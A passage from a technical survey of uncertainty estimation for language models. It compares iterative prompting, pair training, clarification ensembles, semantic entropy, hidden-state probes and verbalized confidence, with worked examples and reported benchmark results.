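In the earlier example, model A predicts 90/10, model B predicts 10/90, and each is equally likely to be right. The combined prediction starts at 50/50, which has an entropy of 1 bit. If the first answer is the one A favours, A becomes 90% likely to be right, and the probability of getting the same answer again is $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1=0.82$. An 82/18 split has an entropy of 0.680 bits, so the first answer has removed 0.320 bits. The mutual information between one answer and the parameters is 0.531 bits.

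| Model A | Model B | One answer and the parameters (bits) | Two answers (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100/0 | 0/100 | 1 | 1 |
| 90/10 | 10/90 | 0.531 | 0.320 |
| 60/40 | 40/60 | 0.029 | 0.001 |
| 50/50 | 50/50 | 0 | 0 |

The two quantities are equal when each model is certain, but the bound becomes very loose when the models disagree only mildly. In the 60/40 row, the two-answer figure is about 4% of the epistemic uncertainty. Using more earlier answers tightens the bound. With two instead of one, the figure for the 90/10 row rises to 0.411 bits, and it approaches 0.531 as more earlier answers make it clear which model wrote them. A large value is therefore evidence of epistemic uncertainty, but a small value from a single earlier answer is weak evidence against it.

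### Putting the first answer in the prompt

Two independent samples from one checkpoint have no mutual information, so iterative prompting, which Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues proposed in 2024, makes the samples dependent by querying the model repeatedly with its earlier answers in the prompt. As Sharma and David (2025) summarize it in *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation*, the method then groups the responses by meaning and measures the mutual information between successive ones. Strong dependence counts as a sign of epistemic uncertainty.

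A model that has learned that the Swahili word "kichwa" means "head" should keep answering "head" even if the prompt mentions "tail" as an earlier answer. A model that hasn't learned the word should use the earlier answer as evidence and shift towards it. If the question is how a fair coin will land, an earlier "heads" in the prompt should make no difference, because the model has nothing more to learn about the coin.

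Iterative prompting varies the earlier answer in the prompt, so the number is about how much the next answer depends on it. It is a lower bound on epistemic uncertainty only if the checkpoint predicts pairs of answers as though it were averaging over several possible right versions:

$$p(y_1,y_2)=\mathbb{E}_\Theta\big[p_\Theta(y_1)\,p_\Theta(y_2)\big].$$

Ordinary training does not guarantee that a model's predictions take this form.

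### A test on generated code

Sharma and David adapted iterative prompting to programming, where "the same answer" has an exact meaning: two programs are equivalent if they behave identically on every possible input. For each programming problem, the procedure has six steps:

1. Sample five programs from the model and record their log-probabilities.
2. Append each program to the original prompt, query the model again and record the probabilities of the responses.
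3. Divide each log-probability by the length of the program, and turn the result back into a probability.
4. Group equivalent programs into clusters.
5. Add up the probabilities within each cluster and rescale them to sum to one. This gives $\mu(i)$, the probability of cluster $i$, and $\mu(t\mid i)$, the probability of cluster $t$ when the prompt contains a program from cluster $i$.
6. Compute the mutual information:

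$$\hat I=\sum_i\mu(i)\sum_t\mu(t\mid i)\,\ln\frac{\mu(t\mid i)}{\sum_j\mu(j)\,\mu(t\mid j)}.$$

The inner sum is the KL divergence between one prompt's prediction and the average prediction over all the prompts. The prompts replace the ensemble's members, so the estimate again has a ceiling of $\ln 5$, or 1.61 nats, for five programs.

Step 3 divides each log-probability by the program's length because the programs are about 200 tokens long, which makes their probabilities tiny. One of Sharma and David's example programs has a log-probability of −850, and a computer normally rounds $e^{-850}$ to zero. Dividing by length avoids this but also greatly changes the distribution. If the log-probabilities of two 200-token programs differ by 40, one program is $e^{40}$ times as likely as the other. After the division, it is only $e^{0.2}$, or 1.22, times as likely.

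For step 4, Sharma and David use symbolic execution, which runs a program on symbols instead of concrete inputs. For each path through the program, it records the conditions for taking that path and the resulting expressions for the variables. A tool then searches for an input on which two programs behave differently. If it finds none within ten seconds, the programs go into the same cluster, so programs that are hard to analyse can share one even when they differ.

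Sharma and David tested the method on LiveCodeBench, a set of problems from programming competitions, and measured correctness as the share of test cases that the model's top-ranked program passed. For OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, the correlation between mutual information and correctness was −0.22 on the 239 easy problems and −0.24 on the 332 medium ones. Correctness tended to fall as mutual information rose, as expected, but a correlation of −0.22 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in correctness. Semantic entropy over the same kind of clusters had a correlation of −0.56 with correctness on the easy problems. The correlation was still −0.51 when they ignored the model's probabilities and gave all five programs equal weight. That version also works with models whose probabilities aren't available, whereas calculating mutual information requires them.

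Sharma and David suggest that mutual information did worse because the problems are unambiguous, so there was little aleatoric uncertainty to remove. This would explain why it had no advantage, but not why it did so much worse. If all the uncertainty is epistemic, every plausible version of the model is certain of its answer, and the two-answer figure equals the total entropy, as in the first row of the table above. The shortfall more likely comes from the small sample, the length adjustment, or a model that does not respond to its prompt as the theory requires.

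The comparison also needs some caution because the paper's formula for semantic entropy adds up the negative log-probabilities of the clusters without weighting them by probability, so it is not an entropy. The paper's worked example of mutual information comes to 2.18 nats for three clusters, where the maximum is $\ln 3$, or 1.10.

### Copying from the prompt

The main weakness of iterative prompting is that a language model may repeat text from its prompt for reasons unrelated to ignorance. Suppose a model knows that a coin is fair but, when its prompt contains an earlier result, copies that result 64% of the time and otherwise picks at random. Its answer then matches the earlier result with probability $0.64+0.36\times0.5=0.82$, the same as with the 90/10 and 10/90 models. The mutual information between the answers is therefore again 0.320 bits, although this model has no epistemic uncertainty.

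Copying invalidates the step in the derivation that sets $I(Y_1;Y_2\mid\Theta)$ to zero, because the second answer now depends on the first even when $\Theta$ is known. The copying model and the ignorant one also give every pair of answers the same probability, so no calculation on those probabilities can distinguish them.

A model might also take a repeated question as a request for a different answer. If it then gave the opposite of its first answer 82% of the time, the mutual information would still be 0.320 bits, because its value is the same whether the second answer tends to repeat the first or contradict it. This case can at least be recognised, because averaging over the versions that might be right can never make an answer less likely after it has appeared once.

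Agents face this problem even when nobody repeats a question, because, as Lin and colleagues point out, each step takes the agent's own earlier outputs as input. If an agent repeats a failed search, it may have no better idea, or it may be continuing the pattern in its prompt. Sharma and David did not measure how much of the dependence in their experiments came from copying.

### Training on pairs of answers

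One reply is to train the model to use an earlier answer only as far as the answer is informative. In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) train the model on questions that each have two independent answers, such as labels from two human annotators. The model learns to predict the first answer from the question, and the second from the question and the first answer. They call using the first answer to predict the second "cheating". Cheating improves the model's predictions unless it already knows how the answers to a question are distributed, in which case the first answer adds no information and copying it makes the predictions worse.

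The theory considers groups of questions that the model cannot distinguish. A coin-flip model may predict 50% because every coin in the group is fair, or because the group mixes coins biased towards heads with coins biased towards tails. Both predictions are calibrated, meaning they match the average frequency in the group. A model calibrated on pairs predicts $p(y_1,y_2)$ as the group's average of $p(y_1)\,p(y_2)$, which is the form that iterative prompting must assume. The true answer distribution of the particular question corresponds to $\Theta$.

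Pair training varies the first answer, as iterative prompting does, but it measures the model's failure to learn distinctions between questions. The measure includes failures caused by a badly chosen architecture as well as by too little data.

Johnson and colleagues measure the dependence with a variance instead of mutual information. Let $p_1(y)$ be the probability of $y$ as the first answer and $p_2(y\mid y)$ its probability as the second answer after $y$ has already appeared. Then

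$$\hat V(y)=p_1(y)\,\big[p_2(y\mid y)-p_1(y)\big].$$

For a calibrated model, the first product is the average of the squared true probability, and subtracting $p_1(y)^2$ leaves the variance of the true probability around the model's prediction. In the 90/10 example, $\hat V=0.5\times(0.82-0.5)=0.16$. Computing the variance directly gives the same value, because the true probability is either 0.9 or 0.1, both 0.4 away from the predicted 0.5, and $0.4^2=0.16$. The calculation needs only two scores for the answer, one of which is already computed when the model generates it.

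They also define a confidence, $C(y)=p_1(y)/p_2(y\mid y)$, and prove that for calibrated models, the share of generated answers with a true probability of zero is at most one minus the average confidence. In one experiment, a small model that had not learned digit 2506 of π gave the statement "That's spelled S E V E N" a log-probability of −6.11, which rose to −3.75 after the statement had appeared once. The confidence is therefore $e^{-6.11+3.75}=0.094$. The many other possible phrasings lower both probabilities, but this effect largely cancels in the ratio, without any clustering by meaning.

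Their most convincing evidence comes from images, where the true distribution of answers is available. More than 50 people had labelled each image, so Johnson and colleagues could compare each method's predicted squared error with the actual error. The table gives both errors for an ensemble of eight networks and for the best pair-trained network. In the harder version of the test, they scrambled the centre of each image and added extra classes.

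| Method | Version | Predicted error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight | Original | 0.014 | 0.053 |
| Pair training | Original | 0.054 | 0.052 |
| Ensemble of eight | Harder | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Pair training | Harder | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's error almost tripled while its disagreement stayed the same, presumably because its members failed in similar ways. This is a serious problem for the view that several versions of a model will disagree where they lack knowledge.

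Pairs of answers can also be used to check a prediction from any other method. Suppose a model predicts "yes" with probability $\hat p$, the true probability is $p$, and $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two independent answers, coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Because the answers are independent, the product $(y_1-\hat p)(y_2-\hat p)$ equals the squared error $(p-\hat p)^2$ on average. Johnson and colleagues use such products to construct confidence intervals without assumptions about how the data arose. One answer per question is not enough to separate the prediction's error from the randomness of the outcome in this way.

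The results on text are encouraging but come from very small models. Johnson and colleagues trained a 19-million-parameter model on true statements about individual digits of π, with early digits appearing more often. They sampled 120 statements about each of the first 3,000 digits, and the share of false statements was usually slightly below the guaranteed limit. However, the model was not perfectly calibrated. Its confidence was sometimes above 1, which the theory rules out, and in rare cases reached about 10,000, mostly when the first statement was malformed.

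Another experiment used a task closer to an agent's. An 85-million-parameter model learned to cross a grid with a frozen lake by imitating experts who always knew which patch of ice was unsafe. The model could see the unsafe patch only half the time. Both paths in a training pair avoided the same patch, so the first path revealed information that the model might lack. When the patch was hidden, filtering by confidence rejected the paths across the lake and kept the ones around it. Each answer was a whole path, and the score distinguished having a choice of safe routes from not knowing which patch was unsafe.

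Most language models lack the data for pair training, because ordinary text rarely contains two independent answers to the same question. Johnson and colleagues suggest collecting pairs for fine-tuning but did not test this on a large model. The score also measures the model's ignorance of what the people who answered would say. If they share a misconception and the model has learned it, the second answer will not depend on the first, and the score will be zero even though the model is wrong.

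### Clarifying the question

Iterative prompting tries to keep ambiguity out of the score. Input clarification ensembling uses ambiguity as the thing to measure. For the question "Who is the president of this country?", a language model writes clarifications such as "This country refers to the US". The model under study answers each clarified question several times, and the average over clarifications takes the place of the average over parameters:

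$$H(Y\mid x)=\underbrace{I(Y;C\mid x)}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_C\big[H(Y\mid x,C)\big]}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

Here $C$ is the clarification. Because disagreement between clarifications points to ambiguity, the formula attributes the mutual information to aleatoric uncertainty and the remaining entropy to epistemic uncertainty, the reverse of the standard decomposition. For predictions of 90/10 and 10/90, the numbers are identical in both cases and only the names change:

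| What differs between A and B | Mutual information (0.531 bits) | Average entropy (0.469 bits) |
|---|---|---|
| The version of the model | Epistemic | Aleatoric |
| The clarification of the question | Aleatoric | Epistemic |

The remainder is epistemic only if ambiguity in the input is the sole source of aleatoric uncertainty. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* states this assumption and acknowledges that its reading departs from the traditional definition. The request "Name a prime number" is clear but has many correct answers, so a model that gives varied correct answers would wrongly get a high epistemic score. The opposite error is more worrying. A model that confidently gives the same wrong answer every time gets an epistemic score of zero.

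The aleatoric score detected ambiguous questions with an AUROC of 0.717 on a set of 200. The AUROC rose to 0.898 when clarifications from the dataset replaced those written by GPT-4. So the score measures the ambiguity that the clarifying model finds, and it may miss subtle ambiguities.

The paper's experiment used total uncertainty, not the epistemic term alone, to predict wrong answers from gpt-3.5-turbo on 200 questions from each dataset. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, total uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.723, compared with 0.638 for semantic entropy and 0.704 for asking the model how confident it was. On GSM8K, it had an AUROC of 0.897, compared with 0.882 for semantic entropy. With so few questions, a gap of 0.01 or 0.02 is weak evidence that one method is better. The "clarifications" in this test only rephrased the questions, so they varied the wording rather than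 the interpretation.

### Replacing clusters with degrees of similarity

Clustering answers by meaning treats every pair of answers as either the same or different. "Extremely high" and "somewhat high" must either share a cluster or count as no more alike than two unrelated answers. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (Walha, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) still uses clarifications but replaces the clusters with a continuous measure of similarity.

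The Spectral Uncertainty method samples in two stages. GPT-4o first writes up to ten clarifications of the question, and the model under study then answers each one ten times. Another model turns every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The method uses the embeddings to compute a similarity between 0 and 1 for each pair of answers and collects these in a matrix $K$.

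The entropy comes from the eigenvalues of $K/n$, where $n$ is the number of answers. These eigenvalues are never negative and add up to one, so they can take the place of probabilities:

$$H_{\mathrm{VN}}=-\sum_i\lambda_i\log_2\lambda_i.$$

This is the von Neumann entropy, which comes from quantum physics. For two answers with similarity $s$, the eigenvalues are $(1+s)/2$ and $(1-s)/2$. The entropy is 0 bits for identical answers and 1 bit for unrelated ones. At a similarity of 0.8, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1, so the entropy is 0.469 bits.

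The entropy of all the answers together is the total uncertainty. Walha and colleagues treat the average entropy within each clarification as epistemic and the rest as aleatoric. Like input clarification ensembling, their method varies the interpretation of the question, and its information term measures ambiguity. It also identified ambiguous questions better, with AUROCs of 0.692 and 0.604 for two models, compared with 0.635 and 0.595.

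Walha and colleagues also used total uncertainty to predict wrong answers on 300 questions from each of two datasets. The table gives the AUROC for Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick.

| Dataset | Model | Semantic entropy | Input clarification | Spectral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Phi-4 | 0.847 | 0.895 | 0.919 |
| TriviaQA | Llama 4 Maverick | 0.716 | 0.828 | 0.848 |
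| Natural Questions | Phi-4 | 0.762 | 0.819 | 0.816 |
| Natural Questions | Llama 4 Maverick | 0.702 | 0.749 | 0.750 |

The comparison with semantic entropy is uneven because semantic entropy used ten answers per question, while the two clarification methods used up to 100 and also used GPT-4o. The two clarification methods are easier to compare with each other because they use the same kind of sampling. The spectral version scored about two points higher on TriviaQA and about the same on Natural Questions. As with input clarification ensembling, the epistemic term was not tested separately.

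Small samples can also move uncertainty from one term to the other. Suppose a question is clear, GPT-4o writes ten clarifications anyway, and the model knows so little that it gives ten answers to each, all 100 of them unrelated. The ten answers to each clarification have an entropy of $\log_2 10$, or 3.32 bits, and all 100 together have 6.64 bits. The method wrongly attributes the 3.32-bit difference to ambiguity, only because ten answers are too few to show how widely the model's guesses are spread.

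### Rewording the question and letting the answers interact

A model may answer a question wrongly in one wording and correctly in another. Feng, Htut and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Uncertainty*, argue that the model then has the knowledge but fails to retrieve it, so repeating a single wording gives a misleading measure of its uncertainty. Their method, DiverseAgentEntropy, asks varied questions that all require the same fact, including paraphrases and questions that approach it from another angle.

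Five copies of one model each answer a different variant of a question. The copies, which Feng and colleagues call agents, then interact in pairs. In each round, a copy sees the question and the latest response of another copy that disagrees with it, and keeps or revises its answer to the original question. The process stops when all the copies agree, when every copy has kept its answer for two rounds, or after a fixed number of rounds.

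The score is the entropy of the final answers, with more weight on copies that changed their answers less often. A copy that changed its answer $r_j$ times in $R$ rounds gets a weight proportional to $R-r_j+1$. Suppose that, after four rounds, four copies agree and have changed their answers 0, 0, 1 and 1 times, while a fifth disagrees and has changed its answer 3 times. The relative weights are 5, 5, 4, 4 and 2, so the dissenting answer gets 10% of the total and the entropy is 0.469 bits. With equal weights, it would be 0.722 bits.

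This quantity reflects whether the model settles on one answer when challenged with different wordings and its own conflicting answers. It is not a mutual information, and Feng and colleagues do not split it into two parts. They prove that the final answers converge on what the model knows, but the proof assumes that nearly every round of interaction brings the copies closer to that answer on average. That assumption is a large part of what the proof is meant to establish.

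The experiments support the claim about wording. Feng and colleagues found that on questions where all five copies of Claude 3 Sonnet or Llama-3-70B eventually agreed on the correct answer, about 19% of the first-round answers had been wrong. Across five datasets combined, the score predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.833 for Claude and 0.713 for Llama, compared with 0.792 and 0.694 for semantic entropy over five samples. The interaction takes several times as many model calls as the five samples, so part of the gain may come from extra computation.

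Feng and colleagues also examined 50 questions whose answers the model definitely did not know. The copies failed to agree on 36% of them and settled on "I don't know" for 54%. On the remaining 10%, they agreed on a wrong answer, which gives an entropy of zero. Unanimous "I don't know" answers also have zero entropy, so the method has to detect them separately and decline to answer.

In another test, one copy kept giving a plausible wrong answer. Performance fell slightly, and less for Claude than for Llama. This suggests that another answer in the prompt can mislead a model, though it is only indirect evidence about copying from the prompt. Iterative prompting gives a model a higher uncertainty score if it switches to an earlier answer, whereas in DiverseAgentEntropy, if the last dissenting copy switches, all five agree and the uncertainty falls to zero.

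## The case for cheaper signals in place of mutual information

Some researchers think mutual information is not worth the effort of estimating it. Kuhn and colleagues considered it but decided against it because it is hard to estimate for very large models and needs special methods and extra computation. They wanted a score that works on existing models as released. According to *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), most later work on language models has also used less demanding approximations, because repeated statistical trials on such large models take too much computation.

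Besides saving computation, simpler signals can be enough for someone who just wants to know which answers to distrust. They can judge a score by how well it predicts errors, and in the tests on generated code and mathematics described earlier, mutual information had little or no advantage over entropy.

### Semantic entropy step by step

Semantic entropy needs only samples from one model:

1. Sample several answers to the same question, typically ten.
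2. Take the answers one at a time and compare each with one member of every existing meaning cluster. If two answers imply each other, put the new one in that cluster. If no cluster matches, start a new one.
3. Estimate the probability of each cluster.
4. Compute the entropy of these probabilities.

If the model's probabilities are available, step 3 adds up the probabilities of the answers in each cluster and rescales the totals to sum to one. Otherwise, it uses the share of answers in each cluster. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) calls this version discrete semantic entropy and reports that it performs about as well.

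Suppose a model gives ten answers to the question of what "kichwa" means. Six mean "head", three mean "tail" and one means "hand". The discrete semantic entropy is

$$-(0.6\log_2 0.6+0.3\log_2 0.3+0.1\log_2 0.1)=0.442+0.521+0.332\approx 1.30\text{ bits}.$$

The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers agreed in meaning and 3.32 bits if they all differed. This plug-in estimate tends to be too low for small samples unless corrected.

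Kuhn and colleagues' original formula averages $-\log p$ over the clusters with equal weight. In this example it gives 1.93 bits, although the entropy of three clusters can be at most 1.58 bits. Farquhar and colleagues weight each cluster by its probability, as the definition of entropy requires.

Ten generations take about ten times as much computation as one, compared with about 250 times for the five-member ensemble described earlier. Clustering the answers can add very little to this. Ten answers form at most 45 pairs, and Kuhn and colleagues compared them with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which checks a pair faster than their 30-billion-parameter model generates a token. Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 for the comparisons, which takes more computation.

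With ten generations from the 30-billion-parameter model, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. Counting the distinct meanings among the generations gave 0.79 and 0.66. On TriviaQA, the model produced an average of 3.89 distinct meanings for questions it got wrong and 1.89 for questions it got right.

Farquhar and colleagues tested six newer models on five datasets. The average AUROC over the 30 combinations was 0.790 for semantic entropy and 0.691 for entropy over exact wordings. They also extended the method to longer texts by splitting GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 factual claims. A language model wrote questions that each claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. Each claim's score was the average semantic entropy over its questions. This works, but it multiplies the number of generations needed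 for every paragraph.

### When semantic entropy measures missing knowledge

Farquhar and colleagues say they do not distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Semantic entropy measures how widely a model's answers spread, whatever the reason. A model asked for a prime number that gives three different primes in the same 6–3–1 split also scores 1.30 bits, although every answer is correct.

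The two kinds of uncertainty can be separated only with an extra assumption. If a question has exactly one right answer, a model with full knowledge would always give it. Every plausible right version of the model is then certain of its answer, the aleatoric term is zero, and the decomposition reduces to

$$H(\bar p)=I(Y;\Theta).$$

Semantic entropy then equals the mutual information over meanings if the checkpoint's answers are spread the same way as the average prediction $\bar p$. Ordinary training does not guarantee this. The spread also depends on the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely tokens.

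Researchers can make the one-answer assumption roughly true by choosing suitable questions. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) studies epistemic uncertainty with factual and mathematical questions that have clear-cut answers, and treats any remaining ambiguity as negligible. That is reasonable for an experiment, but users do not limit themselves to questions with clear-cut answers.

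*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) examined how uncertainty scores change when the assumption fails. When a question had several valid answers, the scores for correct answers rose and overlapped more with those for wrong ones. Ambiguous questions, by contrast, scored lower than wrong answers, because the models tended to pick one interpretation and answer it consistently, almost never asking for clarification. Semantic entropy can therefore miss uncertainty about what the user meant, or mix it with other kinds.

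*Mind the Ambiguity* (2026), a paper on medical questions, describes the same weakness in methods based on entropy, hidden states and agreement between samples. It treats them all as measures of total uncertainty and notes that they perform much worse when questions are vague.

One way to reduce computation is to measure ambiguity separately. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) does this using the possible interpretations of a question, without having the model answer each one. The answers add nothing new if they faithfully reflect the interpretations, and they can distort the result if they also reflect what the model knows. For example, "Who won the championship in 2024?" could refer to many sports, but the question would look clear if the model named the same team every time. Skipping the answers avoids most of the generations that the clarification methods in the previous section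 need. However, unlike the terms of the decomposition, this ambiguity score and semantic entropy do not add up to total uncertainty.

Semantic entropy also misses consistent errors. Farquhar and colleagues use it to detect confabulations, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, when asked about the target of the drug sotorasib, one model sometimes gave the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, its semantic entropy is zero. Several versions of the model might give different answers, but sampling from one checkpoint cannot reveal that.

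### Predicting semantic entropy from hidden states

Even ten generations per question may be too many for a system that answers millions of them. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) sample multiple generations only to train a probe, a simple classifier that then predicts semantic entropy from the model's hidden states. A hidden state is the list of numbers, usually several thousand, that one layer of the model computes at one token.

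For each training question, the model writes one answer, and the researchers store a hidden state. They then sample ten more answers, compute the discrete semantic entropy $H_j$ and label it high or low. The threshold between high and low is the value that makes the two groups as uniform as possible:

$$\gamma^*=\arg\min_\gamma\Big[\sum_{H_j<\gamma}(H_j-\bar H_{\text{low}})^2+\sum_{H_j\ge\gamma}(H_j-\bar H_{\text{high}})^2\Big].$$

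Here $\bar H_{\text{low}}$ and $\bar H_{\text{high}}$ are the averages of the two groups. For entropies of 0, 0.2, 1.5 and 1.9, the threshold falls between 0.2 and 1.5. The probe then learns weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$P(\text{high entropy}\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w^\top h+b)}}$$

matches the labels. Nobody needs to know the right answers to the training questions. Once the probe is trained, each prediction takes only a few thousand multiplications on a hidden state that the model has already computed.

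Kossen and colleagues trained probes for models with between 3.8 and 70 billion parameters. For short answers, the probes distinguished high from low semantic entropy with AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.95, and usually did better with later layers. They worked almost as well on the hidden state at the end of the question, so a system could use them to decide against answering before it generates any text.

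To check that a probe responds to uncertainty, Kossen and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B a passage containing the information needed for each TriviaQA question. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions also fell, although it had never trained on questions with passages. This is good evidence that the probe does more than recognise topics, but it may still use shortcuts on some datasets. The results for Llama-2-7B were unusually good on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, and Kossen and colleagues think this is because many of them are yes-or-no questions. These allow few different meanings, so they tend to have low entropy.

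An alternative is to train a probe directly on whether the model's answers are right. Kossen and colleagues found that, on questions like those in the training data, these correctness probes predicted wrong answers about as well as semantic entropy probes. When they trained both kinds on all but one of their question sets and tested them on the remaining one, the semantic entropy probes had an average AUROC 2 to 11 points higher, depending on the model and the length of the answers. One explanation they offer is that uncertainty is a property of the model, whereas correctness depends on outside facts and sometimes on noisy labels. A correctness probe may also learn which topics a model is good at, which doesn't help with new topics.

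The probes performed worse than semantic entropy computed from ten samples. *SEReDeEP* (2025), which uses the probes to detect false statements in answers based on retrieved documents, reports that they lose about 10% of precision. This small loss is acceptable if the alternative is ten generations for every answer.

Compared with mutual information, a probe has all the limitations of semantic entropy and adds its own prediction errors. Its training target does not distinguish missing knowledge from uncertainty between several valid answers, so more training data would not enable the probe to distinguish them. It also needs access to hidden states. The "new" data in these tests was another set of short questions, and answering those is very different from editing files as an agent.

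### Feature gaps

Many systems give a language model a document and ask a question about it. In this setting, the model's epistemic uncertainty often comes from failing to find or use something in the document, rather than from not knowing a fact. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (Bakman, Kang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score for this case that takes little compute and is meant to isolate epistemic uncertainty.

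They compare the model's prediction $p$ for the next token with the prediction $p^*$ of an ideal model that lacks no knowledge or ability:

$$\underbrace{-\sum_y p^*(y)\log_2 p(y)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{H(p^*)}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^*\,\|\,p)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

This definition compares one model with one ideal, rather than averaging over many plausible versions of a model as mutual information does, so it can be positive for a single checkpoint. Suppose the ideal prediction is 90/10. A model that predicts 50/50 has 0.531 bits of epistemic uncertainty, and one that confidently predicts 10/90 has 2.54 bits. The definition gives a confident mistake a higher uncertainty than a guess, which semantic entropy cannot do.

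The problem is that nobody has the ideal model. Bakman and colleagues approximate it by the same model with the best possible prompt, which they cannot find either. They can, however, relate the two models' predictions to their final hidden states, $h^*$ and $h$. The model multiplies its final hidden state by a matrix $W$ to get a score for each token, then turns the scores into probabilities. Moving from $h$ to $h^*$ changes each token's score by at most $\|W\|\,\|h^*-h\|$. The rescaling that makes the probabilities sum to one changes their logarithms by at most the same amount again. Measured in nats, the divergence therefore satisfies

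$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^*\,\|\,p)\le 2\,\|W\|\,\|h^*-h\|.$$

This is only an upper bound. If the hidden states are close, the predictions must be close, but distant hidden states can still give the same prediction.

To estimate the distance, Bakman and colleagues assume that directions in the space of hidden states correspond to meaningful features, and that three of them account for most of the gap. These are relying on the document, understanding it and being honest. They find each direction by running the model on the same example with two different prompts:

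| Feature | One prompt | The other prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance on the document | Look at the context | Use your own knowledge |
| Understanding | The document with the right answer added | The document alone |
| Honesty | Be honest | Be a liar |

The method subtracts one hidden state from the other for each example and takes the direction in which the differences vary most. For a new answer, it measures how far the model's hidden states point in each of the three directions and adds the results with fixed weights. This takes three short multiplications and no extra samples.

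The training uses 256 examples labelled by whether the model's answer was right. These labels determine which layer to use for each feature and how much weight each feature gets. The calculation no longer involves the ideal model, whose hidden states are never measured, and the weights are those that best predict correctness. The theory motivates the choice of features, but the final score comes from a supervised error detector with three inputs.

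It detects errors well. The table compares its AUROC with that of semantic entropy over five samples and that of SAPLMA, a classifier trained on hidden states with the same 256 labels. The questions in Qasper are about scientific papers, those in HotpotQA require combining several passages, and those in NarrativeQA are about long stories.

| Model | Dataset | Semantic entropy | SAPLMA | Feature gaps |
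|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qasper | 0.672 | 0.747 | 0.753 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HotpotQA | 0.690 | 0.728 | 0.780 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | NarrativeQA | 0.723 | 0.675 | 0.740 |
| Mistral-7B | Qasper | 0.696 | 0.691 | 0.759 |
| Mistral-7B | HotpotQA | 0.689 | 0.733 | 0.714 |
| Mistral-7B | NarrativeQA | 0.751 | 0.713 | 0.651 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qasper | 0.671 | 0.752 | 0.733 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 0.651 | 0.762 | 0.761 |
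| Qwen2.5-7B | NarrativeQA | 0.695 | 0.688 | 0.707 |

Feature gaps beat semantic entropy in eight of the nine cases but beat SAPLMA in only five, so their advantage over semantic entropy may come mostly from having labels. They failed to beat semantic entropy only with Mistral-7B on NarrativeQA. About 13% of the stories there exceed the 32,000 tokens the model can process, and Bakman and colleagues think the features become unreliable at such lengths. Agents may have the same problem, because their histories can also get very long.

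They also trained each method on one dataset, tested it on another, and reported that feature gaps held up better than SAPLMA. All three datasets involve answering questions from a supplied text, so these tests don't cover other kinds of task.

The claim that the method needs very few labels is less convincing. Bakman and colleagues use a measure that is 0 for rejecting answers at random and 100 for rejecting all the wrong ones first. When they used 64 labels instead of 256, Llama's score on Qasper hardly changed, but Mistral's fell from 59.5 to 38.3 and Qwen's from 58.5 to 41.1. Semantic entropy, which uses no labels, scored 51.6 for Mistral and 41.4 for Qwen.

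### Asking the model

The simplest approach is to ask the model whether its answer is right. Kadavath and colleagues proposed this in 2022 and called it P(True). In Farquhar and colleagues' version, they sample several answers from the model, then show it the full list and ask whether the most probable one is true or false. The score is the probability the model assigns to "true". The prompt can also include up to 20 solved examples, each labelled with whether the proposed answer was right.

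This version of P(True) needs no less compute than semantic entropy, since it takes the same samples and a further pass over a long prompt. It was also less accurate, with an average AUROC of 0.698 compared with 0.790 over the 30 combinations of models and datasets. It appeared to improve with model size, so its disadvantage may be smaller for models more capable than the largest one tested, which had 70 billion parameters. P(True) gives the probability that an answer is right, which many users want, but it does not show whether a low value comes from missing knowledge or from a vague question.

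A model can also state its confidence in words or as a number, which adds only a few tokens to the output and requires neither samples nor access to probabilities. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) argues that this is the only workable option for agents built on commercial models. Many providers do not give access to token probabilities or hidden states. Training a separate estimator requires labelled runs, and sampling several times at every step costs too much and makes the user wait.

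The cost argument is strong, but Matsnev overstates the access problem by listing sampling methods as inapplicable to models behind a provider's interface. Farquhar and colleagues ran discrete semantic entropy on GPT-4 using only its text output, so a developer who can afford the samples can still use a sampling method.

Matsnev also draws on an argument by Kirchhof and colleagues that the standard split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty does not suit interactive systems. If a user's request is vague, the uncertainty is aleatoric for a system that must answer now, but epistemic for one that can ask a question. Matsnev therefore has the agent report, at each step, its confidence that its next action will help and its uncertainty about the request. The uncertainty score is 0 when the request is fully specified, 0.5 when the user probably has an unstated preference, and 1 when critical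 details are missing. If the score is at least 0.5, the agent must ask for clarification.

Matsnev tested this with five models on two tasks, online shopping and a text simulation of household chores, after removing details from half of the requests. Matsnev scored the prompts by F1, which combines the share of clarifying questions that were justified with the share of vague requests that the agent caught. The two-number prompt averaged 0.68 on the household tasks and 0.46 on shopping, compared with 0.39 and 0.18 for a prompt for a single confidence value.

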